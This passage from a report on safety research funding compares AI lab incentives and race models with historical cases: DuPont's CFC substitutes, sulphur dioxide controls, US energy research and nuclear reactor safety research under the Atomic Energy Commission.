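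A single increase in fines would also not keep the safety share steady in a growing market, because it would raise the amount of safety work without changing how slowly that work grows relative to the market. With r = 1, if the market grows tenfold, accident costs must also rise tenfold for safety work to grow tenfold.

### Spillovers

The supplier's problem is an example of a spillover, a benefit of research that goes to those who didn't pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, lists spillovers and large upfront costs among the reasons AI companies do too little safety research.

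Suppose a safety method would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $60 million to each of five equal labs. It would be worth $300 million to them in total, but no lab would pay for it alone, because that lab would lose $40 million. The labs could share the cost, but each would prefer to let the other four pay. A lab that developed the method could also keep it secret and sell it, but other labs might then not adopt it, even though their using it would benefit the public.

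Capability research has spillovers too, since rivals copy successful ideas. Spillovers lower the safety share only if labs capture less of the benefit from safety research than from capability research. That seems likely for work on catastrophic risk, where most of the benefit goes to people outside the industry, and less likely for work that makes a lab's own chatbot more reliable.

Spillovers also explain a low safety share better than a falling one. If a lab always captures a fifth of the benefit, it will do too little safety research at every market size, but its research can still grow as fast as the market. Upfront costs may even help safety research catch up. In the example, if the market doubles and the method becomes worth $120 million to each lab, any lab can afford to develop it alone. Growth could produce safety research in bursts, as one project after another becomes profitable,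 but it would have much less effect on projects whose benefit to the lab stays near zero.

### Races between labs

A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that wealth may not make people cautious if they fear their competitors. A country that expects a rival to conquer it may build dangerous technology no matter how rich it is.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins.

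Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival wins safely, and at e = 1, it considers that as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which everybody knows everybody's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing a level just under s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. It has no reason to undercut as long as

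s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4.

Adding teams usually shrinks the lead. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/(n + 1) for n teams. At maximum enmity, the average chance of avoiding disaster equals that lead, which is 33% with two teams and 17% with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's main result is that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more for winning than skill does. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows the race is close can see how much it might gain from a small cut in safety.

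The model doesn't imply that more investment always makes a race more dangerous. Investment that brings in new competitors narrows the lead, but if training costs drive most labs out, the lead may widen. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft thesis, finds that a team with a large enough advantage can choose the socially best level of safety and still win. In another of Currie's models, racers eventually stop once they are rich enough, provided the race itself makes them richer. These preliminary results suggest that the gap between labs may matter more than their total spending.

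Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models, is an example of this kind of pressure. The company dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

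That condition resembles the formula, in which a smaller lead leaves less room for safety. A promise that lapses when rivals are close gives the least protection when the race is tightest. Still, Anthropic may have had a reasonable argument, since the world may be no safer if a more careful lab pauses and a less careful one takes the lead. The change concerned when to stop development, not how much safety research to do, so it is evidence of competitive pressure rather than of a falling safety share. Anthropic did pause some of its training after the break-ins that summer.

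### Dividing a lab's computing power

Gan asks how a regulator should divide one lab's chips between capability research, safety research and customers, starting from the earlier 50/5/45 split. The regulator wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe without harming customers too much or delaying any new capability by more than 12 months. Gan does not model rivals directly, but uses the 12-month limit to represent the risk that one might overtake the lab.

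To raise safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10%, the regulator could take five percentage points from customers or from capability research. The first option cuts customers' computing power by 11% but does not delay new capabilities. The second slows capability research by only about 5%, because in Gan's baseline the pace of research depends on the square root of its computing power.

Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. It also keeps the lab at each dangerous level for longer. Customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would free up when it finished.

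Whether safety research should take computing power only from customers or also from capability research depends mainly on how many of the chips released by capability research customers can use. In the baseline, customers are the better source if they will get more than 63.5% of all computing power once the frontier stops advancing. They will get 95% if they can use all the released chips, so the computing power for safety should come from them. If they can't use any, their share will stay at 45%, and capability research should contribute as well.

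This advice depends on how the chips are initially split. If capability research starts with more than about 64% of them, taking some away delays it so little that it becomes the better source of chips for safety, even when customers could use all the released chips. Gan notes that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A more ambitious safety programme also strengthens the case for taking chips from capability research, because each further cut to customers' chips hurts them more than the last.

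Gan's other main recommendation is to do extra safety work early, because knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger at every later stage. Customers also lose less if their service is cut early, when the models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips. If the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, shifting resources from customers to safety work, mostly in the early months, lowers it to 14%. Like the earlier 75% and 51%, these figures depend on assumed risks.

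In the growth models, the best timing is the opposite, with safety's share rising later as people get richer. Gan traces the difference to three assumptions: the regulator gives lost services the same weight at every date, the danger ends when the frontier stops advancing, and safety knowledge depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety rather than the amount. The last assumption is the most open to doubt. If the amount mattered, a lab whose computing power doubled every six months could learn far more from the same share later, and the case for starting early would be weaker.

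Gan also tested rules that the regulator fixes before knowing how safety research works. A constant safety share set this way does almost as well as the best constant share chosen with full knowledge, unless safety work also advances capability, as much real safety work does.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

The models differ most in who makes the decision and what that decision-maker stands to lose.

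| Model | Who decides | When safety gets more | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | A planner | As people get richer, if γ > 1 + β | How fast extra consumption loses its value |
| Aschenbrenner | A planner | As the economy grows, if ε > β or γ is high enough | Whether risk grows with the economy |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | A planner | After a threshold date | Policy responds to technology |
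| Tsoy | A supplier and competing firms | As the market grows, though the share falls unless accidents become costlier | Companies bear the cost of accidents |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Rival teams | When the leader pulls ahead or enmity falls | The first team to finish wins everything |
| Gan | A regulator | When the regulator requires it, preferably early | What released chips are worth to customers |

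Tsoy's market model and the race model come closest to how AI companies make decisions today, but they apply to different dangers. A travel agency can see that its chatbot has misled a customer and switch to another supplier. Nobody can switch suppliers after a catastrophe, so a company that expects to win the race has much less to gain from preventing one. Because Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes and the race model has no customers, competition can encourage safety in the first and discourage it in the second.

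For ordinary failures, the safety share should be least likely to fall where the companies that can prevent accidents also pay for them, and where those costs rise as fast as sales. Researchers could check this by comparing AI products used in medicine or law with cheap consumer chatbots. If safety spending rises no faster for the medical and legal products, customers are putting less pressure on suppliers than Tsoy's model assumes.

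## What happened to research on cleaner technology when policy weakened?

DuPont, the American chemical company, stopped its research on substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation receded, and resumed it in 1986, when the threat returned. The market for the harmful chemicals grew for most of that time, so the case is close to a direct test of whether commercial growth alone leads to protective research.

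Most of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the company that causes it, as with the AI risks that companies have the least reason to study. A cleaner process earns its inventor little unless a rule or a tax makes customers want it. Pollution control also has a much longer history than AI safety, with several decades of patents and several changes toward stronger or weaker policy.

### Why research stays with the established technology

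The theory of directed technical change explains why researchers crowd into one kind of technology and what might move them. In the version by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, an economy has a clean sector and a dirty one, and scientists choose which sector's machines to improve. A successful scientist earns the profit on the better machine for one period, so everybody goes where the expected profit is higher:

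clean profit / dirty profit = (η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1 − α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

The subscripts c and d stand for clean and dirty. η is the chance that a research project succeeds, p is the price of the sector's output, L is the number of workers in it, A is the quality of its existing machines, and α is machines' share of production, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third.

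Prices encourage research in the less advanced sector, because its product is scarcer and sells for more. Past knowledge encourages research in the more advanced sector, because each invention improves on the one before. Market size encourages research in the sector with more workers, because more of them will use a better machine.

The balance depends on how easily buyers can switch between the two products, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, the profit ratio is roughly (A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)). The table shows the result when clean machines are half as good as dirty ones.

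| How buyers use the two products | ε | Profit from clean research, relative to dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly together | 0.5 | 1.26 |
| As fairly good substitutes | 3 | 0.40 |
| As close substitutes | 10 | 0.02 |

In the model, when clean and dirty products are substitutes, all the scientists work on dirty machines. That widens dirty technology's lead, so the next year's scientists have an even stronger reason to do the same. This continues until the environment collapses, unless a government intervenes or the dirty sector runs short of a resource it needs.

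A temporary subsidy can permanently shift research toward clean technology if it lasts long enough. Suppose clean machines start half as good as dirty ones, and improve by 2% a year once a subsidy has drawn every scientist to them. They catch up after about 35 years, and from then on scientists prefer clean research even without the subsidy. But if the government ends the subsidy after 20 years, clean machines will be only 74% as good as dirty ones. With ε = 3, clean research would then earn about two-thirds as much as dirty research, so every scientist would return to dirty research and clean machines would stop improving.

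If the government starts ten years late, dirty machines will have improved by another 22%, and the clean research subsidy must last 45 years instead of 35. In one simulation by Acemoglu and colleagues, where clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes and the planner cares almost as much about the future as the present, a ten-year delay is as harmful as losing 8.5% of consumption. They recommend combining a pollution tax with a research subsidy. In another simulation, a government using only the tax would have to set it 40 times higher at the start.

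Redirecting research doesn't always end the harm. If buyers can switch between the products but not very easily (an ε between 1 and 1.5 with these numbers), a subsidy still moves all the scientists to clean research. But demand for the dirty product keeps rising as the economy grows, so preventing disaster takes permanent policy.

Unlike the model's scientists, real industries don't switch from one kind of research to the other all at once, but they do seem to tend to stay on the same path. In a 2023 review of later work, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues present evidence that firms' choices between green and dirty innovation depend on what they have done before.

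### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable and non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont then had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, joined other companies in funding $3–5 million of academic research, and asked politicians to wait two or three years for the results.

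Consumers acted before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other large brands followed, and the United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. Replacing CFC sprays took little invention, because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the change came too fast for DuPont to bring a less harmful propellant to market, so in this case public pressure reduced the harm without rewarding DuPont's research.

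CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and air conditioning, because the machines needed a chemical that behaved much like a CFC. By the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the rules beyond aerosols and eventually banning CFCs altogether. DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against the plan, and the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little sympathy for new regulation. The EPA never adopted the proposal, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

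Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the halt to politics, cost and weaker scientific evidence. In reports of 1982 and 1983, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. The dates make the weaker evidence look less important than the other two reasons. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, writes that manufacturers' research on substitutes ended around 1981. If that is right, the lower estimates came too late to cause the halt, though they may have prolonged it. Greenpeace's hostile pamphlet *Du Pont* also dates the suspension to Reagan's arrival in office in 1981.

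DuPont blamed the market. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes could never compete because they cost more. According to Dugoua, manufacturers at the time expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. This explanation is nearly the same as the political one, because demand for the substitutes depended on regulation. While CFCs remained legal, no refrigerator maker would pay several times more for a chemical whose only advantage was protecting the ozone layer, so the expected market disappeared along with the expected regulation.

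Worldwide production of CFCs fell slightly after the American aerosol ban but started rising again in the early 1980s, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Growing sales of refrigerators and car air conditioners gave the industry more money and, as it turned out, a bigger problem to solve, but it didn't restart its research on substitutes.

#### The return in 1986

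British scientists announced in 1985 a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted a loss that large or that fast, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. Environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and EPA officials argued that only an 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

DuPont resumed its research on CFC substitutes when it expected regulation, before any new law required it. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the evidence. They found that growth in CFC use for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the earlier fall in aerosol use, and that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in nearly every scenario. Steed and the head of the industry alliance also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry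 acted first. That September DuPont publicly backed international limits and moved decidedly towards substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, a year later.

DuPont also stood to gain. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity after the aerosol ban left American factories with too much capacity. The substitutes required sophisticated chemical engineering, so DuPont would have few competitors, and it projected prices five to ten times those of the main CFCs. Customers could afford these prices because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. Only regulation could create such a market, which explains why DuPont could oppose new rules in 1980 and support an international treaty in 1987.

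In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. It hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that by January 1990 the company had spent more than $100 million researching substitutes and expected to spend as much as $1 billion on new plants and other costs over a ten-year transition.

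Other companies also began working on alternatives to CFCs. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described how the treaty and DuPont's decision made a neglected field competitive. Petroferm, a small Florida firm whose researchers had mostly worked on petroleum, began developing a solvent to replace CFCs in cleaning. The electronics industry switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, which removed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. These examples show why research inside the companies that make a harmful product may be a poor guide to how much research a rule will produce.

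The discovery of the ozone hole changed scientific opinion and politics at the same time, so this case can't fully separate their effects. DuPont's officials always said they had followed the science. Even if they had, the company would have struggled to sell expensive substitutes while rivals sold cheap CFCs, so it needed a rule that bound everyone.

The threat of regulation could also discourage research. Some of DuPont's substitutes still damaged the ozone layer a little, and in 1990 environmental groups wanted limits on those too. DuPont warned Congress that even the possibility of such limits would deter investment in developing the substitutes. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound, because a company will spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a replacement only if it expects it to stay legal long enough to pay for itself.

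### Patents and papers after the Montreal Protocol

Dugoua measured the treaty's effect on research across the whole industry. She searched scientific articles and American patents for the names of 14 chemicals that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. The numbers of articles and patents mentioning them were low and fairly flat before 1987, and both rose steeply afterwards.

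A rise after 1987 could have many causes, such as a general boom in chemical research. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with 28 hazardous air pollutants that industry used in similar ways but that had nothing to do with ozone. She chose pollutants whose patent and article counts had followed a similar trend before 1987. Her estimate of the treaty's effect is the rise in the substitutes' counts minus the rise in the pollutants' counts over the same years.

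Many patents mention several substitutes, so counting each chemical separately counts some patents more than once. Her second method avoids this by treating the 14 substitutes as a single group and comparing it with a weighted mix of pollutants. The weights are chosen so that the mix matches the group's history before the treaty.

| Method | Extra patents a year | Increase | Extra articles a year | Increase |
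|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each substitute separately | 21 per substitute | almost 400% | 13 per substitute | 576% |
| All 14 as one group | 84 in total | about 135% | 49 in total | about 177% |

The patent figures end in 1992 and the article figures in 1995. Both methods show a large effect, but the lower figures are the safer estimate of its size because 40% of the patents mentioned more than one chemical.

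Patents climbed gradually after governments signed the treaty, and the effect became statistically clear only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them at the signing, causing a single jump. The gradual rise is therefore evidence against the argument, made by some writers, that the treaty succeeded because the industry had already solved the problem. Chemists had known many of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to test them for toxicity, learn to make them cheaply and redesign equipment to use them.

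The treaty's timing also depended a good deal on political accidents. Reagan overruled his own administration to approve it, and Britain, the strongest European opponent, passed the presidency of the European Community to countries that supported the treaty. This makes it less likely that a research breakthrough led to the treaty rather than the treaty leading to the breakthrough.

Patents for CFC substitutes that consumers never encountered rose about as much as patents for CFC substitutes as a whole, so consumer pressure probably didn't cause the increase. Dugoua also knew of no grant or subsidy programme for research on the substitutes. If there was none, regulation produced the increase without public research money.

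The 135% increase in patents was small relative to the price increase that companies faced. An earlier estimate put the price rise from limiting CFC production at 500% to 1,000%. That implies an elasticity of 0.14 to 0.27, so each 1% rise in price went with about 0.2% more patents. A mild rule might therefore have produced very little research.

Besides the signing of the treaty, the estimate also includes the effects of the tighter targets that governments agreed in 1990 and 1992, the national laws that followed, and probably some of the alarm over the ozone hole. Of the 14 substitutes on the list, 12 come from a report issued in December 1988. Chemicals that companies studied in the 1970s and rejected would not be on it, so the patent counts may understate earlier research. That may also be why the counts hardly show the halt in the industry's research programmes around 1981.

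Dugoua's results, published in a journal in 2025, suggest that the Montreal Protocol and the research strengthened each other. The first agreement required only a 50% cut. As companies found cheaper ways to comply, governments could agree on a complete phase-out, which gave companies a reason to look for more. If that is how it worked, a modest rule can lead to a strict one, provided that companies believe governments will enforce it. The Protocol made that easier to believe by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it.

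### Rules, grants and permits for sulphur dioxide

The Montreal case has no public research programme to compare with regulation, but US efforts to control sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, allow that comparison. Coal-burning power plants remove the gas from their smoke with units called scrubbers. The US government has both paid for research on scrubbers and required plants to use them.

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) studied how government action affected SO2 control technology in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*. A companion paper, *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants*, describes the evidence: public research budgets, patents, conference proceedings, interviews with experts, and measures of how costs and performance changed as plants gained experience. It concludes that both regulation and the expectation of it stimulated invention. Public research money appeared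 less effective at this than policies that created demand for the equipment.

A scrubber costs money and produces no electricity, so a power company has no use for a better one unless it has to install one. Research grants can produce a design, but they don't create demand for it. Still, the finding is about invention, and Taylor and colleagues relied heavily on patents to measure it. People tend to patent work they hope to sell, so patent counts may understate the value of public research that trained engineers or improved basic understanding.

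#### Why patents fell under emissions trading

In 1990 Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and let the plants trade emission allowances. Many economists expected this to encourage invention, because a plant that cut its emissions could sell the allowances it no longer needed.

Taylor later studied patenting under this programme and a similar one for nitrogen oxides in the north-eastern and mid-Atlantic states. Berkeley Lab, where she worked, called them the world's two most successful trading programmes. But inventive activity peaked before trading began and fell to lows a few years after it started, according to Legal Planet's (2012) summary of her study from that year.

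She attributed this to allowances being cheaper than analysts had predicted. Companies found unexpectedly many ways to cut emissions before trading started, and many saved their spare allowances. R&D World reports that the stock of saved allowances became especially large in the sulphur dioxide programme. Suppose an invention lets a plant remove another 10,000 tonnes a year. It is worth $6 million a year to the plant if a one-tonne allowance costs $600, but only $1.5 million if the allowance costs $150, so fewer inventors will try to develop it at the lower price.

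The government had not relaxed the limit, and emissions fell as planned. A policy can therefore achieve its goal yet lose its effect on research because compliance turns out to be easy. This does no harm if the target is right. Taylor worried that governments usually have to tighten such targets later, and seldom set one without evidence that industry can meet it. If research has stopped by then, they may lack that evidence.

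Emissions trading produced fewer scrubber patents than the rule before it, but those patents did more to reduce pollution. David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* tested the patents' effects using data from individual plants. Before 1990, new plants had to install scrubbers, and inventors concentrated on making them cheaper to run. Popp found little evidence that those patents helped scrubbers remove more pollution, whereas patents from the 1990s did. A plant that already met a fixed standard gained nothing by going beyond it, but under trading each extra tonne it removed was worth money.

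Emissions trading doesn't always depress research either. Calel notes in *Adopt or Innovate* that earlier programmes cut emissions mainly with equipment that was already available. He found that companies covered by the European Union's carbon market instead increased their low-carbon patenting and research spending, without much sign of an immediate shift to cleaner production. The European limits were due to tighten over decades, which may have given companies a reason to prepare, but the difference could have other explanations.

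### Energy research after 1980

American energy research declined for longer than research on CFC substitutes did. Daniel Kammen and Gregory Nemet report in *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget* that energy fell from 10% of all American research and development in 1980 to 2% by the early 2000s. Part of that drop came from growth in other fields, such as medicine and computing. But even if total research had doubled over the period, energy research would have shrunk by 60%.

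Companies cut energy research when the government did. In ACCESS Magazine, Kammen and Nemet report that private energy research fell by half between 1991 and 2003, and that the 2005 federal budget cut public funding by another 11%. *US energy research and development*, a longer study by the same researchers, also finds widespread declines in patenting. Private money therefore did not replace public money, even though Americans kept buying more energy.

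The decline extended beyond clean technology. From the mid-1990s, research spending on renewable energy and efficiency stayed flat, while research spending on fossil fuels and nuclear power fell. Renewables and efficiency must therefore have gained share within energy research, but only because the rest of the field was shrinking.

#### Policy or prices?

Policy was only one of the things that changed after 1980. Oil prices, which had soared in the 1970s, fell and then collapsed in 1986, which removed much of the commercial reason to save energy or replace oil. Popp found that inventors responded to energy prices in American patent data for 1970 to 1994. Dugoua cites his estimate of the long-run elasticity as 0.354, with an average delay of 3.7 years between a change in prices and the change in patenting.

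With that elasticity, halving energy prices would eventually reduce energy-saving patents by about 22%. Dugoua also cites an elasticity of 0.84 to 0.97 for clean-car patents with respect to petrol prices, so halving petrol prices would reduce those patents by 44% to 49%. Cheap fuel could therefore explain a large part of a decline in patents without any change in policy. It explains the cuts in public research budgets less directly, because governments choose those budgets, but politicians also lose interest in energy when it is cheap.

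The same difficulty affects the fall in clean-energy patents after about 2010, which Popp and several co-authors have documented. Patenting had boomed in the 2000s, when oil was expensive and European governments paid generously for solar and wind power. Then Spain, Germany and Italy reduced their subsidies, and hydraulic fracturing made natural gas cheap in the United States. Acemoglu, Aghion, Lint Barrage and David Hémous applied the theory of directed technical change to the gas boom. In their analysis, gas reduces emissions at first by replacing coal, but it also makes clean research less profitable, which can delay or even prevent the move to clean energy.

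Solar panels had also become far cheaper and more standardised by then. Companies kept installing more of them every year while patents fell, as we would expect if inventors had already solved many of the problems that were easiest to patent. If so, some of the fall reflects success. Comparing regions doesn't easily separate the causes. Gas became cheap mainly in America and the largest subsidy cuts were in Europe, but companies sell solar panels worldwide, so both changes would have affected an inventor in Japan or China.

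Research recovered after both declines, with help. Congress greatly increased funding for energy research in its 2009 economic stimulus, which included the first money for ARPA-E, an agency for risky energy projects. Clean-energy patenting began to grow again around 2017, when solar and wind power had become cheap enough to compete often without large subsidies. The theory predicts this recovery once a clean technology has caught up. But more than 25 years passed between the cuts of the 1980s and the 2009 increase, long enough for a generation of researchers to choose other subjects.

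The CFC case is the clearest evidence that policy mattered, because the ban on CFCs had little to do with the price of oil and companies had no other reason to want substitutes. The energy cases are much weaker evidence of this, but they show that an industry's research doesn't always grow with its sales, since energy research fell while energy consumption rose.

### Replacing a product or improving it

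Clean technology usually replaces the harmful product. A refrigerator uses either a CFC or a substitute, and each unit of solar power reduces demand for coal. AI safety work, by contrast, often improves the product that capability researchers are building. An AI agent that handles a company's accounts has to be both clever and reliable to be much use.

The model by Acemoglu and colleagues gives nearly opposite results when buyers use two things together. Researchers move to whichever one is lagging, as the first row of the earlier table shows. They work only on that one until it catches up, then divide their time between the two. If research succeeds half as often in the lagging field, that field ends up with two-thirds of the researchers, because it needs more of them to keep level. A temporary subsidy speeds up the catching-up, but neither the subsidy nor its removal changes the final split.

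If reliability and capability work like this, the share of AI research aimed at preventing ordinary failures should recover on its own after any cut in policy support. Companies' recent interest in control and multi-agent safety fits this prediction, since it grew as they began to use teams of AI agents themselves.

Protection against catastrophic misuse adds little to the product customers pay for. The closest comparison is to the scrubber, which a power company attaches to a plant that would produce the same electricity without it. Power companies wanted better scrubbers when rules required them, and research on scrubbers slowed when complying became cheap.

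This also limits what temporary support could achieve. A subsidy for clean energy can end once solar power is cheaper than coal, because buyers then choose solar to save money. A scrubber never reaches that point, since a plant will always cost less to run without one. Unless researchers find safety methods that also make AI systems cheaper or more useful, research on protecting against catastrophe will probably need policy support for as long as the danger lasts.

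## What happened to nuclear safety and secure-computing research when government backing fell?

In the late 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) cut its research on the safety of ordinary nuclear reactors by about a quarter, while American utilities were ordering more of those reactors than ever before. Nuclear power resembles AI more closely than scrubbers or refrigerants do, because a reactor's safety systems are part of the product and an owner whose reactor melts down loses a great deal of money. Secure computing, which the US military began to sponsor in the same decade, resembles AI even more closely, because the technology is software and the first customers wanted protection for themselves. If safety research grows without government support anywhere, it should have done so in these two fields.

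### Safety research during the reactor boom

Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. Manufacturers were also selling designs of 800 to 1,000 megawatts when nobody had run a reactor much larger than 200.

The AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and its regulators couldn't keep up. Between 1965 and 1970 their numbers grew by about 50%, while their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%. That is an elasticity of

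ln(1.5) / ln(7) ≈ 0.21

which happens to equal the earlier estimate for technical AI safety staff against OpenAI's spending on computing. The AEC's regulators reviewed designs instead of doing research, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Larger reactors also needed more safety research, which raised the safety tax described earlier. In a small reactor, engineers trusted the containment building to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. A larger core gives off more heat after it shuts down, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core might break through the containment. The public's safety then depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. Nobody had tested such a system under realistic accident conditions.

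The Atomic Energy Commission's spending on safety research for ordinary light-water reactors fell in the late 1960s. *Containing the Atom*, a history of nuclear regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian J. Samuel Walker, puts the AEC's spending on all safety research at about $24 million in 1963 and $35 million in 1966. Light-water reactors received more than $30 million a year of this in the middle of the decade, but only about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971.

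The Vietnam War and new social programmes had squeezed the federal budget, and the Bureau of the Budget refused the large increases the AEC wanted. The Bureau asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was licensing dozens of reactors it had already judged safe.

The AEC's leaders and their overseers in Congress also prioritized the fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, cut research on light-water reactor safety to pay for research on breeder safety. Victor Gilinsky, who worked at the AEC, told Energy Central that its leaders saw the safety regulators as a hindrance to the breeder and suppressed them.

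Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in 1969 and $7 million in 1970, so most of the money that light-water research lost seems to have stayed within safety research. Total safety spending would therefore have fallen much less than light-water safety spending. But the money went to breeder reactors, which never succeeded commercially, while utilities were building dozens of light-water reactors.

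#### Why the manufacturers didn't pay

The AEC, Congress and the budget office all pressed reactor manufacturers to take over more of the research. The manufacturers were already spending considerable sums designing and testing their own safety systems, and they shared the cost of some studies of pipes and pressure vessels, but they refused to do much more.

Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force, complained that the AEC's research was slow, unfocused and too concerned with accidents that would almost never happen. The manufacturers also believed that their designs were already safe. After one meeting, an AEC adviser had the impression that they thought whoever raised a safety question should pay to answer it.

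Reactor manufacturers' incentives are hard to reconcile with the view that safety research grows as a by-product of capability investment. The manufacturers had strong reasons to avoid a meltdown, but little to gain from an experiment that confirmed what they already believed, and a bad result could delay their sales. AI companies have a similar reason to prefer evaluations that their models will pass.

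### The emergency-cooling tests

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency cooling. They heated a model core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break.

The model was a poor imitation of a power reactor. Its core was nine inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop rather than two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. But nobody had predicted the result, so the calculations that regulators relied on for full-size reactors might be wrong too.

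Manufacturers claimed that the metal tubes around the fuel would hold up as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F. In early 1971, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also reported that the tubes became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. If the tubes shattered, the core could collapse and block the cooling water.

By then the AEC was short of the people and equipment to investigate. Stephen Hanauer, who led its task force on the problem, learned that eight of the 12 researchers supporting the main Idaho project would lose their jobs within months unless more money arrived. Staff there had taken the test model apart to build a better one and had no money to put it back together.

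The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and at first didn't tell its overseers in Congress. The Washington Post broke the story in May 1971. According to the NRC, the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had by then, for the first time, asked the budget office for more money for light-water safety research. Critics reversed the budget office's old question and asked why the AEC was licensing reactors before it had finished the research.

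In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling, which some of its own laboratory scientists also doubted. It held public hearings from January 1972 to July 1973 to settle the matter. The hearings exposed the disagreement inside the AEC and weakened its claim that the remaining questions were minor. The final rules limited the temperature of the fuel tubes to 2,200°F, far below the level manufacturers had called safe.

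#### Did the budget cuts cause the delay?

The main experiment meant to settle the question of emergency cooling was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small working reactor in which researchers would deliberately cause a leak. In 1967 they expected to start the nuclear tests in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC had postponed them to late 1974.

Walker thinks tight budgets may not have been the main reason for LOFT's delays. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project badly. The AEC also changed LOFT's purpose in 1967, from watching a core melt to testing the emergency cooling, and the redesign halted most construction for two years. Shaw's strict quality standards delayed the project further.

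The cuts had a clearer effect on smaller projects. Researchers had to suspend or end a number of tests, and the Idaho contractor laid off staff. The number of new reactors was soaring at the time, and the failed tests showed that nobody had solved the problem, so neither a drop in reactor building nor a lack of remaining work explains the cuts.

Congress dealt with the conflict of interest by abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation and was required by law to have its own research office, while a different agency took over developing new reactors. Officials who wanted a breeder reactor could no longer take the money from the regulators' research.

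### After Three Mile Island

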